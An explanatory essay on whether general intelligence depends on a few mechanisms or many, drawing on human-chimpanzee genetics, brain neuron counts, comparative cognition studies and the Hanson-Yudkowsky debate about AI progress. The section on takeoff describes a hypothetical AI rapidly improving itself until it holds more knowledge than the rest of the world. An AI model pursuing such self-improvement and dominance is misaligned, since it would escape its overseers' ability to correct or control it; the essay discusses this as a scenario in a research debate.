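# Does general intelligence rest on a few mechanisms or many? The argument from human evolution

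## The argument and the two questions in it

Humans are a single species with one basic brain design, and they have used that brain to take up farming, writing, mathematics, programming and space flight. Researchers call the ability behind this range general intelligence, which means being able to learn and perform well across many kinds of tasks, including tasks that played no part in the system's selection or design.

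Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about what general intelligence consists of. Some hold the few-mechanisms view, that a small number of learning procedures or design features account for most of it. Others hold the many-parts view, that it comes from many specialised parts working together, each contributing a little. Both sides appeal to human evolution, because whatever sets humans apart from chimpanzees arose within a few million years, and because brains were for a long time the only working example of general intelligence to study.

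The dispute is more about the architecture of a mind (its overall design and learning procedure) than its content (the detailed knowledge and skill it holds). A newborn has nearly all of the architecture and very little of the content. Nobody in this debate thinks the content of an adult mind is small.

### The argument in steps

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, gives a compact version of the argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He points out that not much evolution happened between chimpanzees and humans, yet humans, with one brain design, invented science, computers and rocket ships, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. The full argument runs as follows.

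1. Humans excel at tasks for which evolution never selected them.
2. Their nearest living relatives, the chimpanzees, do not.
3. Little time and little genetic change separate the two species.
4. So a small set of changes was enough to produce very broad ability.
5. So a small part of what a human brain contains is the basis of general intelligence.
6. So an AI would need only that part.

The first two steps are fairly safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate them in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book about the dangers of advanced AI. Their examples are a peregrine falcon diving through the air at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale diving miles below the surface of the sea. Humans have flown faster and dived deeper than either in metal vehicles, though their distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than a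 spear. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that generality comes in degrees and that nobody has a mature formal theory of it. The second step also needs qualifying, because other animals may have some general intelligence. *Evolution of general intelligence*, a review of animal studies, reports that the evidence in rodents and primates is consistent with this, but that the tests still need validating. Step 3 depends on measurements of genomes and brains.

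Step 4 is persuasive because humans are ahead at so many different tasks. If shipbuilding, smithing and fighting with a spear each depended on a separate part of the brain, evolution would have had to improve each part separately, and there was no occasion for that. In a separate essay, *General intelligence*, Yudkowsky concludes that these tasks must share subproblems, such as controlling a movement in real time and correcting its errors, and that humans became better at those subproblems. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would have missed the shared subproblems, because ships and anvils look so different.

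This is a good argument for shared mechanisms, but it does not show that there are few of them. Fifty mechanisms might each contribute to every task, and Yudkowsky leaves the number open. His summary lists new algorithms, improvements to existing ones, bigger brains and "other resources", all added to what primates could already do.

### A small addition to a large base

The weakest step is the fifth. If a bridge over a strait one kilometre wide is missing its last ten metres, no cars can cross. Once engineers add those ten metres, ten thousand cars cross the next day. The addition is one per cent of the bridge and accounts for the whole increase in traffic, but it would carry nobody over the strait without the other 990 metres.

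Steps 1 to 4 are about the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Step 5 is about the whole human brain, most of which chimpanzees also have in some form. A small difference between the two species therefore does not show that the whole brain is simple. Yudkowsky made this point in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), six years before the debate that made the chimpanzee comparison well known among AI researchers. The paper describes a line of ancestors that grew smarter and more complex without being generally intelligent, until their accumulated complexity included all the tools needed for evolution to produce general intelligence by accident. On this account, general intelligence came last and rests on everything before it.

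People who agree about the facts of evolution guess differently about how much of human intelligence comes from the older part. Michael Nielsen, who wrote a textbook on neural networks, considers in LibreTexts' *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* the possibility that the key to intelligence lies mostly in what humans and chimpanzees share, which would make the human brain "just a minor upgrade". He then guesses the opposite, and says he does so for lack of a more compelling argument. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), thinks nearly all of human intelligence comes from the older part. When Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Richard Sutton*, objected that no animal can go to the moon, Sutton replied that understanding a squirrel would take us "almost all the way there" to understanding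 human intelligence, and that language is "a small veneer on the surface".

Sutton's case also shows that the bridge does not prove the many-parts view. A base can be very old and provide most of general intelligence, yet still rest on a few procedures. Sutton thinks it does, and he names two, learning to predict what will happen and learning by trial and error what to do. Comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot settle whether the base rests on few procedures or many, because both species have it.

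*Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page that collects the arguments in this debate, distinguishes two possibilities. A "secret sauce" would be a big breakthrough that accounts for general intelligence, while a "missing gear" would be a small change that makes an otherwise complete system work. The page lists the gap between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that would fit either.

There may also be no separate part to find. According to *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, another page on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, human brains contain no extra "be very smart" module, and a smooth path leads from brains like a chimpanzee's to brains like ours. If evolution mostly supplied more of the same, step 5 fails in a second way, because the human lead has a cause, but that cause is not a component an engineer could copy on its own.

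That bears on step 6, which still has some merit. As *General intelligence* observes, humans carry specialised equipment for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, and a mind could perhaps do without these and still learn more widely than a chimpanzee. But it is hard to know what is safe to drop. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky gives the example of the brain area that recognises faces, which an early AI would seem not to need. Evidence from patients with brain damage suggested that this area also helps people acquire fine visual expertise of any kind. He also criticises the first AI researchers for leaving out the senses because they assumed that thinking did not involve them. He concedes that "we tried it and it didn't work" proves little by itself, since one could say the same of intelligence that does not walk on two legs.

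### Yudkowsky's dialogue and Hanson's opposition

The chimpanzee comparison entered the debate about AI largely through blog posts that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson exchanged in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky's post of 23 November 2008, *Surprised by Brains*, is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the universe from the start and have never seen an intelligence. Believer predicts that the newly evolved humans, with their brains and language, will design complex machines within centuries. Skeptic answers that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind. Skeptic adds that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with humans, so if humans turn out to be good at trading ideas, chimpanzees should be 95 per cent as good.

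The reader knows that Skeptic is wrong, and the mistake shows that similar genes do not imply proportionately similar abilities. Asked why, Believer says "Good question" and offers several guesses. Learning during childhood may compound. Slightly better mechanisms for abstraction may let a mind search the space of possible designs much faster. A brain may become powerful enough to control itself, which creates a feedback loop. Thinking may have a threshold, so that a mind missing one component is far less capable. Early humans may have started on a steep series of many genetic improvements that chimpanzees had not started on. Or all of these may be true and multiply one another's effects.

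Step 5 does not follow from that list. A path with many changes in sequence fits the many-parts view at least as well as its rival, and the missing gear is the same kind of case as the bridge. Believer also says that improvements will accumulate in ideas rather than in brains, which leaves a large role for culture. Yudkowsky did not offer the dialogue as proof. A reader asked how it differed from a surface analogy, and the reply, which another reader took to be Yudkowsky's, was "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." Further down, he explained that the main purpose was to counter "absurdity bias", the habit of dismissing a prediction because it sounds ridiculous.

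Yudkowsky's 2002 paper is hard to reconcile with the few-mechanisms view that people often attribute to him. He calls intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and compares it to a body with a heart. The heart does not exist to catch prey, but removing it stops the whole system instead of making the animal a slightly slower hunter. He says AI researchers have "physics envy", the hope that one simple process will explain everything, and he admits to a bias against the search for a single essence of intelligence. He did expect an AI project to begin with a primitive general intelligence and build it up, in the reverse of evolution's order, but he warned that a primitive intelligence would not necessarily have a simple architecture.

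Hanson opposed the inference from chimpanzees to AI. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary after a live debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson (2011) identifies the key issue as how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. This is more often called lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large innovations rather than many small ones. Yudkowsky had given six reasons to expect lumpy progress, two of them about chimpanzees. Hanson replied that humans won by accumulating insights through culture, which brings little benefit until it has enough support and a great deal afterwards, so their dominance doesn't require a big advantage in architecture.

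### A few insights, or a few insights that yield a learner

The next stage of the argument uses some basic terms from AI. A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells, and a human brain has on the order of 100 billion of them. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons and joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training means adjusting those strengths over many examples or trials so that the network performs better. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of units. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems.

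In April 2016 Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation investigating AI risk, asked Hanson why he was sceptical of a very rapid advance. In their notes, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he summarises the view he rejects. On that view, human-level intelligence, as the brain implements it, relies on a relatively small number of algorithms or large-scale architectural features. A single new insight could therefore improve AI a great deal and speed up the search for further insights, and AI might need relatively few of them to match or surpass humans in many domains.

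Karnofsky and Berger amended this. They thought a few insights were less likely to make an AI directly better at many things than to yield an AI that learns very quickly how to get better at them. The finished system might be quite complicated even though a small set of learning algorithms or architectures had produced it. This matters for the evidence about brains, because finding hundreds of specialised parts in a capable mind would not by itself refute the few-mechanisms view. A few mechanisms could have produced those parts.

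Hanson answered that the brain appears to have many modules, parts specialised for narrow subtasks, that these differ in structure, and that a single task may draw on many of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one. In a simple example, which is not Hanson's, a task passes through *n* modules in turn, each taking an equal share of the time. An innovation that doubles the speed of one module cuts the total time by 1/(2*n*), which is 25 per cent with two modules and half of one per cent with a hundred.

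The sum holds for a system whose parts all work already, but not for one where a part is missing and the others can't work without it. Hanson's reasoning and the idea of a missing gear can therefore both be right, about different stages in building the same system.

The two sides differ here over how a mind gets its content. Hanson's 2011 summary takes up the conclusion that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat drew from his program Eurisko, that the main obstacle is content and not architecture, because the more one knows, the faster one can learn. On this view, a new learner with an excellent architecture but little knowledge would start slowly, and its builders would need to supply a lot of content. Byrnes thinks the right learner would acquire the content itself. He observes that eight billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can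 work out how.

### Whether the mechanisms must resemble a brain's

This argument is about how many mechanisms general intelligence needs. Whether those mechanisms must resemble the brain's is a separate question. Even if the brain runs on one procedure, a very different one could work just as well.

Each of the four combinations of answers has someone who holds it or comes close. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Nielsen quotes at some length, described the mind as a society of simple and very different processes. As evidence, he pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions and nuclei, each with its own architecture.

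| | Mechanisms like those of a brain | Likeness to a brain not required |
|---|---|---|
| **Few mechanisms** | Byrnes: the cortex, the brain's outer sheet, is more or less one uniform learning algorithm, and future AI will learn in a similar way | Open Philanthropy, in 2016: a few more advances about as significant as deep learning may be enough |
| **Many parts** | Minsky, as quoted by LibreTexts: intelligence comes from "our vast diversity", and the brain's varied regions show it | Hanson, in 2011: vast content and computing power will do most of the work, with architecture a minor addition |

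The right-hand column is defined more loosely than the left. Open Philanthropy and Hanson are there because neither says a system must resemble a brain. They don't deny that copying a brain could work, and Hanson devoted part of the 2008 debate to a future in which people run copies of whole human brains on computers. Yudkowsky's 2002 position belongs in the lower row, somewhere between the columns. He lets designers depart from evolution's methods and calls evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template", but he wants them to replace whatever they remove.

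Sutton is harder to place, since he takes the squirrel as his model but describes its learning in terms of goals, rewards and predictions, without mentioning how its brain is wired. The difficulty comes from the word "like", which can refer to three levels. A system can be like a brain in what it computes, in the procedure it uses, or in the material that carries out the procedure. The vision scientist David Marr made a similar division well known. For example, a shopkeeper adding up a bill on paper and a pocket calculator adding up the same bill both compute the sum. Their procedures differ, because the shopkeeper carries tens and the calculator works in ones and zeroes, and their materials are completely different.

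For some purposes the first level may be enough. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the philosopher Michael Pelczar argues that the inner workings of an intelligent machine need not resemble those of a human brain, and that a comparable pattern of inputs and outputs would do. He concludes that intelligent machines are closer than most people realise.

Most of the dispute about AI is about the second level. Brain-like features, such as memory replay or a workspace that many parts of the system share, concern how brains are organised or learn, and an AI system may have or lack them whatever its chips are made of. Byrnes's claim belongs on this level because he expects a learning algorithm like the cortex's to run on ordinary computer hardware. Sutton's claim also belongs here, though it is less detailed. He thinks a machine should learn from the consequences of its own actions,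 as animals do, and he faults large language models for learning from examples of what people said.

Similarity of material explains the least. Yudkowsky remarks that knowing that neurons carry out human thought does not explain human thought, just as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms does not tell anyone how to build one out of atoms. Enthusiasts for early neural networks advertised them as having the same parallel architecture as the human brain. He says they should have claimed at most the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong, given how complicated real neurons are.

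### Why the answer bears on how fast AI could advance

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over chimpanzees because they disagreed about hard takeoff, a very fast rise of one AI system from modest ability to far beyond human ability. In Hanson's account of the danger, a team finds one powerful insight into the architecture of thinking and builds it into an AI, which then finds the next insight sooner than all the other teams together. Within a few weeks, the system goes from having almost no knowledge to having more than the rest of the world. This could happen only if the insights are few and large. If intelligence has many parts and each improvement helps only a little, rivals have time to copy one another and to trade, and no one system gets far ahead of the rest.

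The number of mechanisms is less closely tied to the speed of progress than either man's summary suggests. Even if intelligence needs a thousand parts, AI could improve suddenly if engineers had built 999 of them without noticing how near they were. Progress could also be slow with a single algorithm, if researchers found it early and then waited for hardware cheap enough to run it. The *Secret sauce for intelligence* page raises this second possibility. Hanson also objects that the first humans kept their lead because chimpanzees could not acquire human genes or copy enough human culture, whereas ideas leak between AI laboratories.

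Yudkowsky and Soares no longer claim to know what sort of addition is missing. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also on their book's site, they write that a model three or four times larger may be enough, or that AI may need an entirely different architecture. They suggest that researchers might know what to watch for if anyone knew exactly what changed in human ancestors.

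## Humans and chimpanzees: how much changed

Biologists can date the split between the human and chimpanzee lines, list most of the differences in DNA and count the cells in a brain, but they don't know which changes in human ancestors contributed most to intelligence. These measurements can be used to test the third step of the argument, that little time and little genetic change separate the two species.

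Humans and chimpanzees have had little time to diverge. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) sequenced the chromosomes of six ape species almost from end to end and dated the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. That is roughly 220,000 to 250,000 generations of 25 years each. Animals have had nervous systems for more than 500 million years, so the human line has been separate for only about one per cent of that time.

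### How much information the genome can hold

A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a text in an alphabet of four chemical letters. Picking one letter out of four takes two bits of information. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters (geneticists call them base pairs, because each letter pairs with a partner on the opposite strand), so it can hold at most

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes,

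which people often round to 750. The true information content is lower. Repeats make up more than half of an ape's genome, and a repeated sequence takes less space to describe than it occupies.

The genome is too small to specify an adult brain connection by connection. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, on common estimates, around 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of every connection's destination would fill some 450 terabytes, more than half a million times the capacity of the genome. Genes can supply rules by which a brain grows and learns, but most of the detail has to come from development and experience.

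The argument from chimpanzees depends on how much of the genome changed. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) reports about 35 million places where a single letter differs, or 1.23 per cent of the letters compared. It also reports about 5 million insertions and deletions, stretches of DNA that one species has and the other lacks. Because these are often longer than one letter, they involve about 90 million letters in total, or 3 per cent of both genomes. *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes* (Varki and Altheide, 2005) therefore puts the total difference at about 4 per cent instead of the familiar 1 per cent.

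From these figures we can roughly estimate how many megabytes it would take to store the human genome as a list of edits to a chimpanzee's. The single-letter differences are about 80 letters apart on average, so eight bits are roughly enough to record the distance to the next one, and two more record the new letter.

| What the row counts | Working | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome | 3.1 billion letters × 2 bits | 775 MB |
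| Single-letter edits | 35 million × 10 bits | 44 MB |
| Sequence present only in humans | about 43 million letters × 2 bits | 11 MB |
| Position and length of each insertion or deletion | 5 million × roughly 20 bits | 12 MB |
| All edits from chimpanzee to human | sum of the three rows above | 67 MB |
| Changes on the human line | half of the edits, since both lines changed | 34 MB |
| Changes in DNA that does something | about a tenth of those | 3 or 4 MB |

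The last row assumes that about a tenth of the genome has a function that a change could disrupt. Estimates of that share vary, but the row probably overstates how many of the differences natural selection favoured, because the consortium concluded that most of them spread by chance, through random drift. The proteins hardly changed, as 29 per cent are identical in the two species and a typical protein differs by two amino acids, with one change in each line of descent.

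The complete ape genomes of 2025 raise the estimate, though it is hard to tell by how much. Yoo and colleagues report that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome does not line up letter for letter with another ape's. That range covers comparisons among all the apes, not just humans and chimpanzees, and part of the mismatch reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA. Storing that share of a genome in full would take another 97 to 212 megabytes. Much of this DNA consists of short sequences repeated thousands of times, which add few instructions. But some of it contains genes, and Yoo and colleagues used software to predict that slightly more than 1,000 genes had been gained, duplicated or lost in the other apes relative to humans.

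The genetic change was a small share of the whole, as the argument requires, but it was large enough to hold many instructions. Three or four megabytes of program text is about 70,000 lines, and a programmer could fit hundreds of separate mechanisms into that. The bound does rule out a large inborn store of specifically human knowledge. Humans did not inherit what they know about physics or programming, which favours the view that the inherited part is a system for learning.

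The bound is also based only on the number of letters that changed, not on the effects of those changes. According to WashU's *Newly completed chimp genome helps scientists learn more about human DNA* (2005), the genomes of humans and chimpanzees differ ten times as much as those of two people, but only a tenth as much as those of mice and rats. Nobody thinks the mental gap between a mouse and a rat is ten times the gap between a chimpanzee and a person. Changing one letter can have no effect or can alter how long a tissue keeps growing.

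### Three genes and the growth of the cortex

Several human genes that probably affected brain growth arose by duplication, a copying error that leaves an extra copy of a stretch of DNA. The 2005 draft was weakest in duplicated regions, because near-identical copies are hard to tell apart. Yoo and colleagues list *SRGAP2C*, *NOTCH2NL* and the *ARHGAP11* family among the human-specific genes that researchers connect with the evolution of the frontal cortex.

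Two of the three act on progenitors, the cells that produce neurons before birth. Early on, progenitors mostly divide to make more progenitors, and later they turn into neurons. If every progenitor doubles once more before the switch, the cortex ends up with twice as many neurons, organized in the same way.

*ARHGAP11B* is a partial copy of an older gene. In 2015 Marta Florio, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put it into mouse embryos, whose cortex is normally smooth. The embryos developed more progenitor cells, and in some of them the cortex began to fold, as it does in humans. The group later traced the effect to a single changed DNA letter that gives the protein a new ending, since a version of the gene without that change did not produce the extra cells. In 2020 Michael Heide, Huttner and colleagues put the gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and the fetuses grew a larger and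 more folded cortex.

In 2018, Ian Fiddes and colleagues studied *NOTCH2NL* in human stem cells and in organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown in a dish. When they deleted the gene, progenitors turned into neurons sooner, which leaves fewer progenitors to keep dividing. Adding the gene to cells that lacked it delayed the switch. People with deletions in this part of the genome often have unusually small heads, and people with duplications often have unusually large ones, though these changes also affect other genes.

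*SRGAP2C* affects the connections between neurons more than the size of the brain. It blocks the older gene it was copied from. When Cécile Charrier, Franck Polleux and colleagues switched it on in mice in 2012, the tiny spines on which neurons receive signals matured more slowly and grew more densely. In 2021 Ewoud Schmidt, Polleux and colleagues found that mice with the gene had more connections between neurons within the cortex and learned more readily to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

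All three experiments point to changes in amounts and timing, and none has found a gene that creates a new way of learning. This fits the idea that evolution supplied more of what was already there. But results from mice with a human gene may not apply to humans, and nobody can remove *ARHGAP11B* from a person to see how much intelligence depends on it. Researchers also found these genes by looking for effects on growth, so they were more likely to miss a gene that altered how neurons learn.

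### Neuron counts in primates, elephants and whales

For decades the usual textbook figure for the human brain was 100 billion neurons, although hardly anyone had counted them. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues devised a quick way to do so. They dissolve a brain into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that come from neurons, count those in a sample under the microscope and scale up to the whole brain. In 2009 they reported about 86 billion neurons for an adult man. About 69 billion were in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, and only 16 billion were in the cortex.

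In rodents, neurons grow larger as brains gain more of them, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons, the human number, would weigh about 35 kilograms. In primates, neurons stay nearly the same size, and brain weight grows in proportion to their number. The human brain comes close to this primate pattern, and Herculano-Houzel concluded that it is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for its size. A chimpanzee's cortex has roughly 6 or 7 billion neurons, and a human's has two to three times as many.

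The human brain might still have grown unevenly, with most of the gain in one important area. The area most often proposed is the front of the cortex, which takes part in planning and self-control. In 2002, Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues used brain scans to compare people and apes. The frontal cortex took up about 38 per cent of the cortex in humans and about 35 to 38 per cent in the great apes. It is much bigger in humans, but roughly in proportion to the rest of the cortex.

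This result does not quite settle the matter, because the frontal cortex includes areas that control movement. The prefrontal cortex, the part in front of those areas, may have gained more. Chad Donahue and colleagues compared scans in 2018 and found that its share of the cortex's grey matter was about 1.2 times as large in humans as in chimpanzees, though researchers disagree over where to draw its boundary in each species. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, favour a developmental explanation for any such difference. The front of the cortex finishes producing neurons late, so a longer period of production enlarges it most, without any selection for planning in particular.

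If evolution scaled up the whole brain, step 5 of the argument is doubtful, because there is no separate new part for an engineer to copy.

An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues found about 98 per cent of them in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion in the cortex. Humans have far more neurons in the cortex, so the elephant is an exception to the rule that more neurons bring more intelligence only if one counts the whole brain.

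Whales are a harder case. From the low density of neurons in related hoofed mammals, Herculano-Houzel's group predicted that even large whales would have only a few billion in the cortex. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues counted neurons in thin slices of brain from long-finned pilot whales and arrived at about 37 billion in the neocortex, more than twice the human number. The two groups used different methods, and sampling errors multiply when a researcher scales up from slices to a whole brain. But if the count is anywhere near correct, the number of cortical neurons cannot be sufficient for human abilities. A whale also has no hands and lives where nobody can light a fire, so its lack of technology is weak evidence about how well it learns. (Some birds create the opposite puzzle, with many neurons packed into very small brains.)

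### One special ability or more capacity

Many linguists and psychologists have looked for a single ability that only humans have. One well-known candidate is recursive syntax, the capacity to use one phrase as part of a larger one, as when "Tom left" is placed inside "Ann knows that Tom left". Some of its supporters trace it to one mutation. Another candidate is theory of mind, the capacity to predict what others will do from what they know and want. If either proposal were right, the few-mechanisms view would have its clearest support, because evolution would have produced general intelligence by adding one component.

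Cantlon and Piantadosi call these theories "silver bullets" and think the whole approach is mistaken. A device for grammar would do little to explain mathematics or toolmaking, and each group of researchers tends to treat its own subject as the explanation. Most of the proposed abilities also have to be learned, and very young children lack them. Another problem with recursion is that people are not very good at it. Few listeners can follow "The rat the cat the dog bit chased escaped", though it contains only two levels of embedding.

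One could reply that evolution added several special abilities. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that such a theory can add another adaptation for every new behaviour, and so predicts very little. This is a fair criticism of the theory as a research programme, but it does not show that the theory is false, because the true explanation may not be the most economical one.

They propose that human ancestors gained a greater general information capacity, the amount of information that a mind can store and pass between its subsystems in a given time. This would have improved perception, memory, attention and reasoning together. The biological basis would be more cortical neurons, produced over a longer period before birth. They say that their theory, unlike earlier ones, is strictly continuous, meaning that human thought contains nothing that apes lack entirely.

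If so, apes should succeed at simple versions of tasks thought to be uniquely human and fail as the tasks involve more information. Many of the results that Cantlon and Piantadosi review fit this pattern. In one study, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first two stages of a puzzle box by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children copied the third. Kanzi, a bonobo trained to understand spoken English, could tell a request to pour water into cola from a request to pour cola into water, which depends on word order, but he had trouble when asked to hand over two things at once.

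Humans should also do better at dull tasks that need no special human skill. In the oddity task, an animal sees three objects and finds food under the one that differs from the others. Chimpanzees needed an average of 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while children aged three to five needed 203 and six-year-olds needed 96. When learning to tell sequences apart, people reached 90 per cent after 30 trials and macaques after 400. The gap was smaller on a test of briefly flashed numerals, where chimpanzees who had practised for a year performed within the human range with five numerals but fell behind with six.

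The hardest thing to explain is how a difference of degree could produce abilities that look entirely new. Cantlon and Piantadosi address this with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule behind a sequence of letters. A learner who can hold only AB or ABA in memory has no reason to suspect a repeating pair, but one who can hold ABAB does. If a learner can hold fewer than four or five items, the rule is rarely shorter than the sequence, so the learner does best to memorise the sequence and has nothing to apply to the next case. With slightly more memory, it becomes worthwhile to look for a rule, which the learner can then apply to other sequences.

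They also cite a theorem about computers. If a machine's working memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)) as the input length *n* increases, it can recognise only patterns that a device with a fixed number of internal states could recognise. Above that threshold, it can begin to recognise others, such as patterns whose later parts must match earlier parts in length. The theorem shows that more memory can bring a new kind of ability, but it concerns how memory grows with input length and does not show that human ancestors crossed such a threshold.

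The main objection is that adult humans' scores on these tests depend on learned skills as well as on their brains. Counting, reading and naming things each make sequences easier to remember. Reindl and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, point out that until recently, studies of sequence discrimination had compared animals only with adult humans. Young children might be much closer to other primates. Few studies had included great apes, which might fall between humans and monkeys. The study also found that both humans and chimpanzees did better when a sequence made causal sense, so a score on arbitrary sequences may underestimate what an animal can remember.

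Cantlon and Piantadosi can answer part of this, because some of their comparisons involve small children, although a three-year-old already speaks and has had a lot of instruction. A better answer comes from a project that trained a child and a bonobo in similar ways from the age of three months, with spoken language and a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15, so a similar upbringing did not close the gap. But this was one child and one bonobo, and a special gift for language would explain the result just as well as greater capacity would.

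The sequence experiments have since led to a dispute. *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* (Lind, Wartel and colleagues, 2025) defends the view that humans became capable of large-scale culture because they became better at representing the order of events. This is a single-trait theory, but the trait is so general that the theory comes close to Cantlon and Piantadosi's position. The two differ on whether other animals have less of the same ability or do something else. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning* (2025) explains that other animals may not store the order at all. Each sight or sound may leave a fading trace, so that AB and BA leave slightly different mixtures, which an animal could slowly learn to tell apart. If so, humans have a mechanism that other animals lack, and strict continuity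 is wrong on this point.

Either way, there must be a reason other species did not follow the same course. More memory can slow learning because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with their length. Ten things to notice can form 100 ordered pairs but 100,000 sequences of five, and an animal that attends to them all needs far longer to learn which ones matter. *Sequences and animal intelligence* (2025) treats this growing burden as central to the evolution of intelligence. Most animals may do better by ignoring order and acting on what is in front of them. Greater capacity would then benefit only a species with a long childhood, good teachers or something else that made the learning easier. This is one reason many researchers give culture a larger role than brain size.

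### From brain growth to progress in AI

Yudkowsky wanted to know what the growth of the human brain implies for machines that improve themselves. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares such a machine to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. It dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The corresponding question for an AI is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

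Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence that intelligence is different. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the later steps in human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it did to get from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor that walked upright, to *Homo erectus*.

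The fossil record supports Yudkowsky on the timing. *Australopithecus* appeared about 4 million years ago with a brain of around 450 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus* followed about 1.9 million years ago, with roughly 950 on average, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago, with about 1,350. Each step took roughly 1.6 to 2.1 million years and added 400 or 500 cubic centimetres. Brains grew this much even though early humans could not use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent changes to itself, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than human progress has been.

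He calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote. Time is a poor measure of how much selection took place, since populations and the pressure on them changed. A steady rise in brain volume also doesn't show how many mechanisms caused it, because slowly turning up one growth control would produce much the same series of skulls as a hundred separate improvements.

Another objection concerns what evolution selected for. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a page by the research group AI Impacts, considers whether the human case makes a sudden jump in AI more likely. The group notes that natural selection favoured short-term survival and reproduction, and did not select directly for ability in physics or engineering. It is far from clear that early humans improved on their predecessors at survival and reproduction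 by much more than those predecessors had improved on their own. If engineering ability had been selected for all along, animals with chimpanzee-sized brains might have been like humans, only somewhat less capable.

AI Impacts treats brain size as a separate argument. If a brain three times as large makes such a difference, then adding hardware to an AI might also bring large and sudden gains. The group answers that developers would already be using a great deal of hardware if it helped that much, unless something else had changed suddenly, such as the discovery of the right algorithm. It is also unsure whether humans succeeded because of superior individuals or because they share ideas in groups, and says that clear evidence of radically superior individuals would strengthen the case for a jump. Cantlon and Piantadosi's figures provide some of that evidence. Three-year-olds learn a rule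 about ten times as fast as chimpanzees, an advantage that doesn't depend on the achievements of a whole civilisation, though their upbringing may contribute to it.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made the point about selection in an influential 2018 essay. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology largely because evolution was never selecting for it, and that humans gained the ability as a by-product of other changes. AI developers, by contrast, test each system for usefulness and build on whatever does best, so they should pass through many systems slightly worse than humans at useful work before they reach one that is better. On this view, the human jump mostly reflects how evolution works and is weak evidence about how a search aimed directly at usefulness would progress.

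Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, split Christiano's reply into two claims and doubted both. He gave a 50 per cent chance to the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for cultural ability all along. One of his reasons was that a modest improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more useful quite suddenly, even under selection for culture. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of learners lasts on average for 1/(1 − *p*) attempts, which is 10 at 90 per cent accuracy and 20 at 95 per cent. A reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can maintain might still rise smoothly.

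Ngo put only a 30 per cent probability on the claim that people, unlike evolution, will continually pursue whatever makes AI more capable. Researchers, like evolution, can overlook useful approaches. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks, the field largely neglected such networks for years. Today, training sets a network's connections, so engineers do not fully understand what they have built and may miss a simple change that would greatly improve it. They may also train a system on tasks that are easy to score and get broader abilities as a side effect, much as evolution did.

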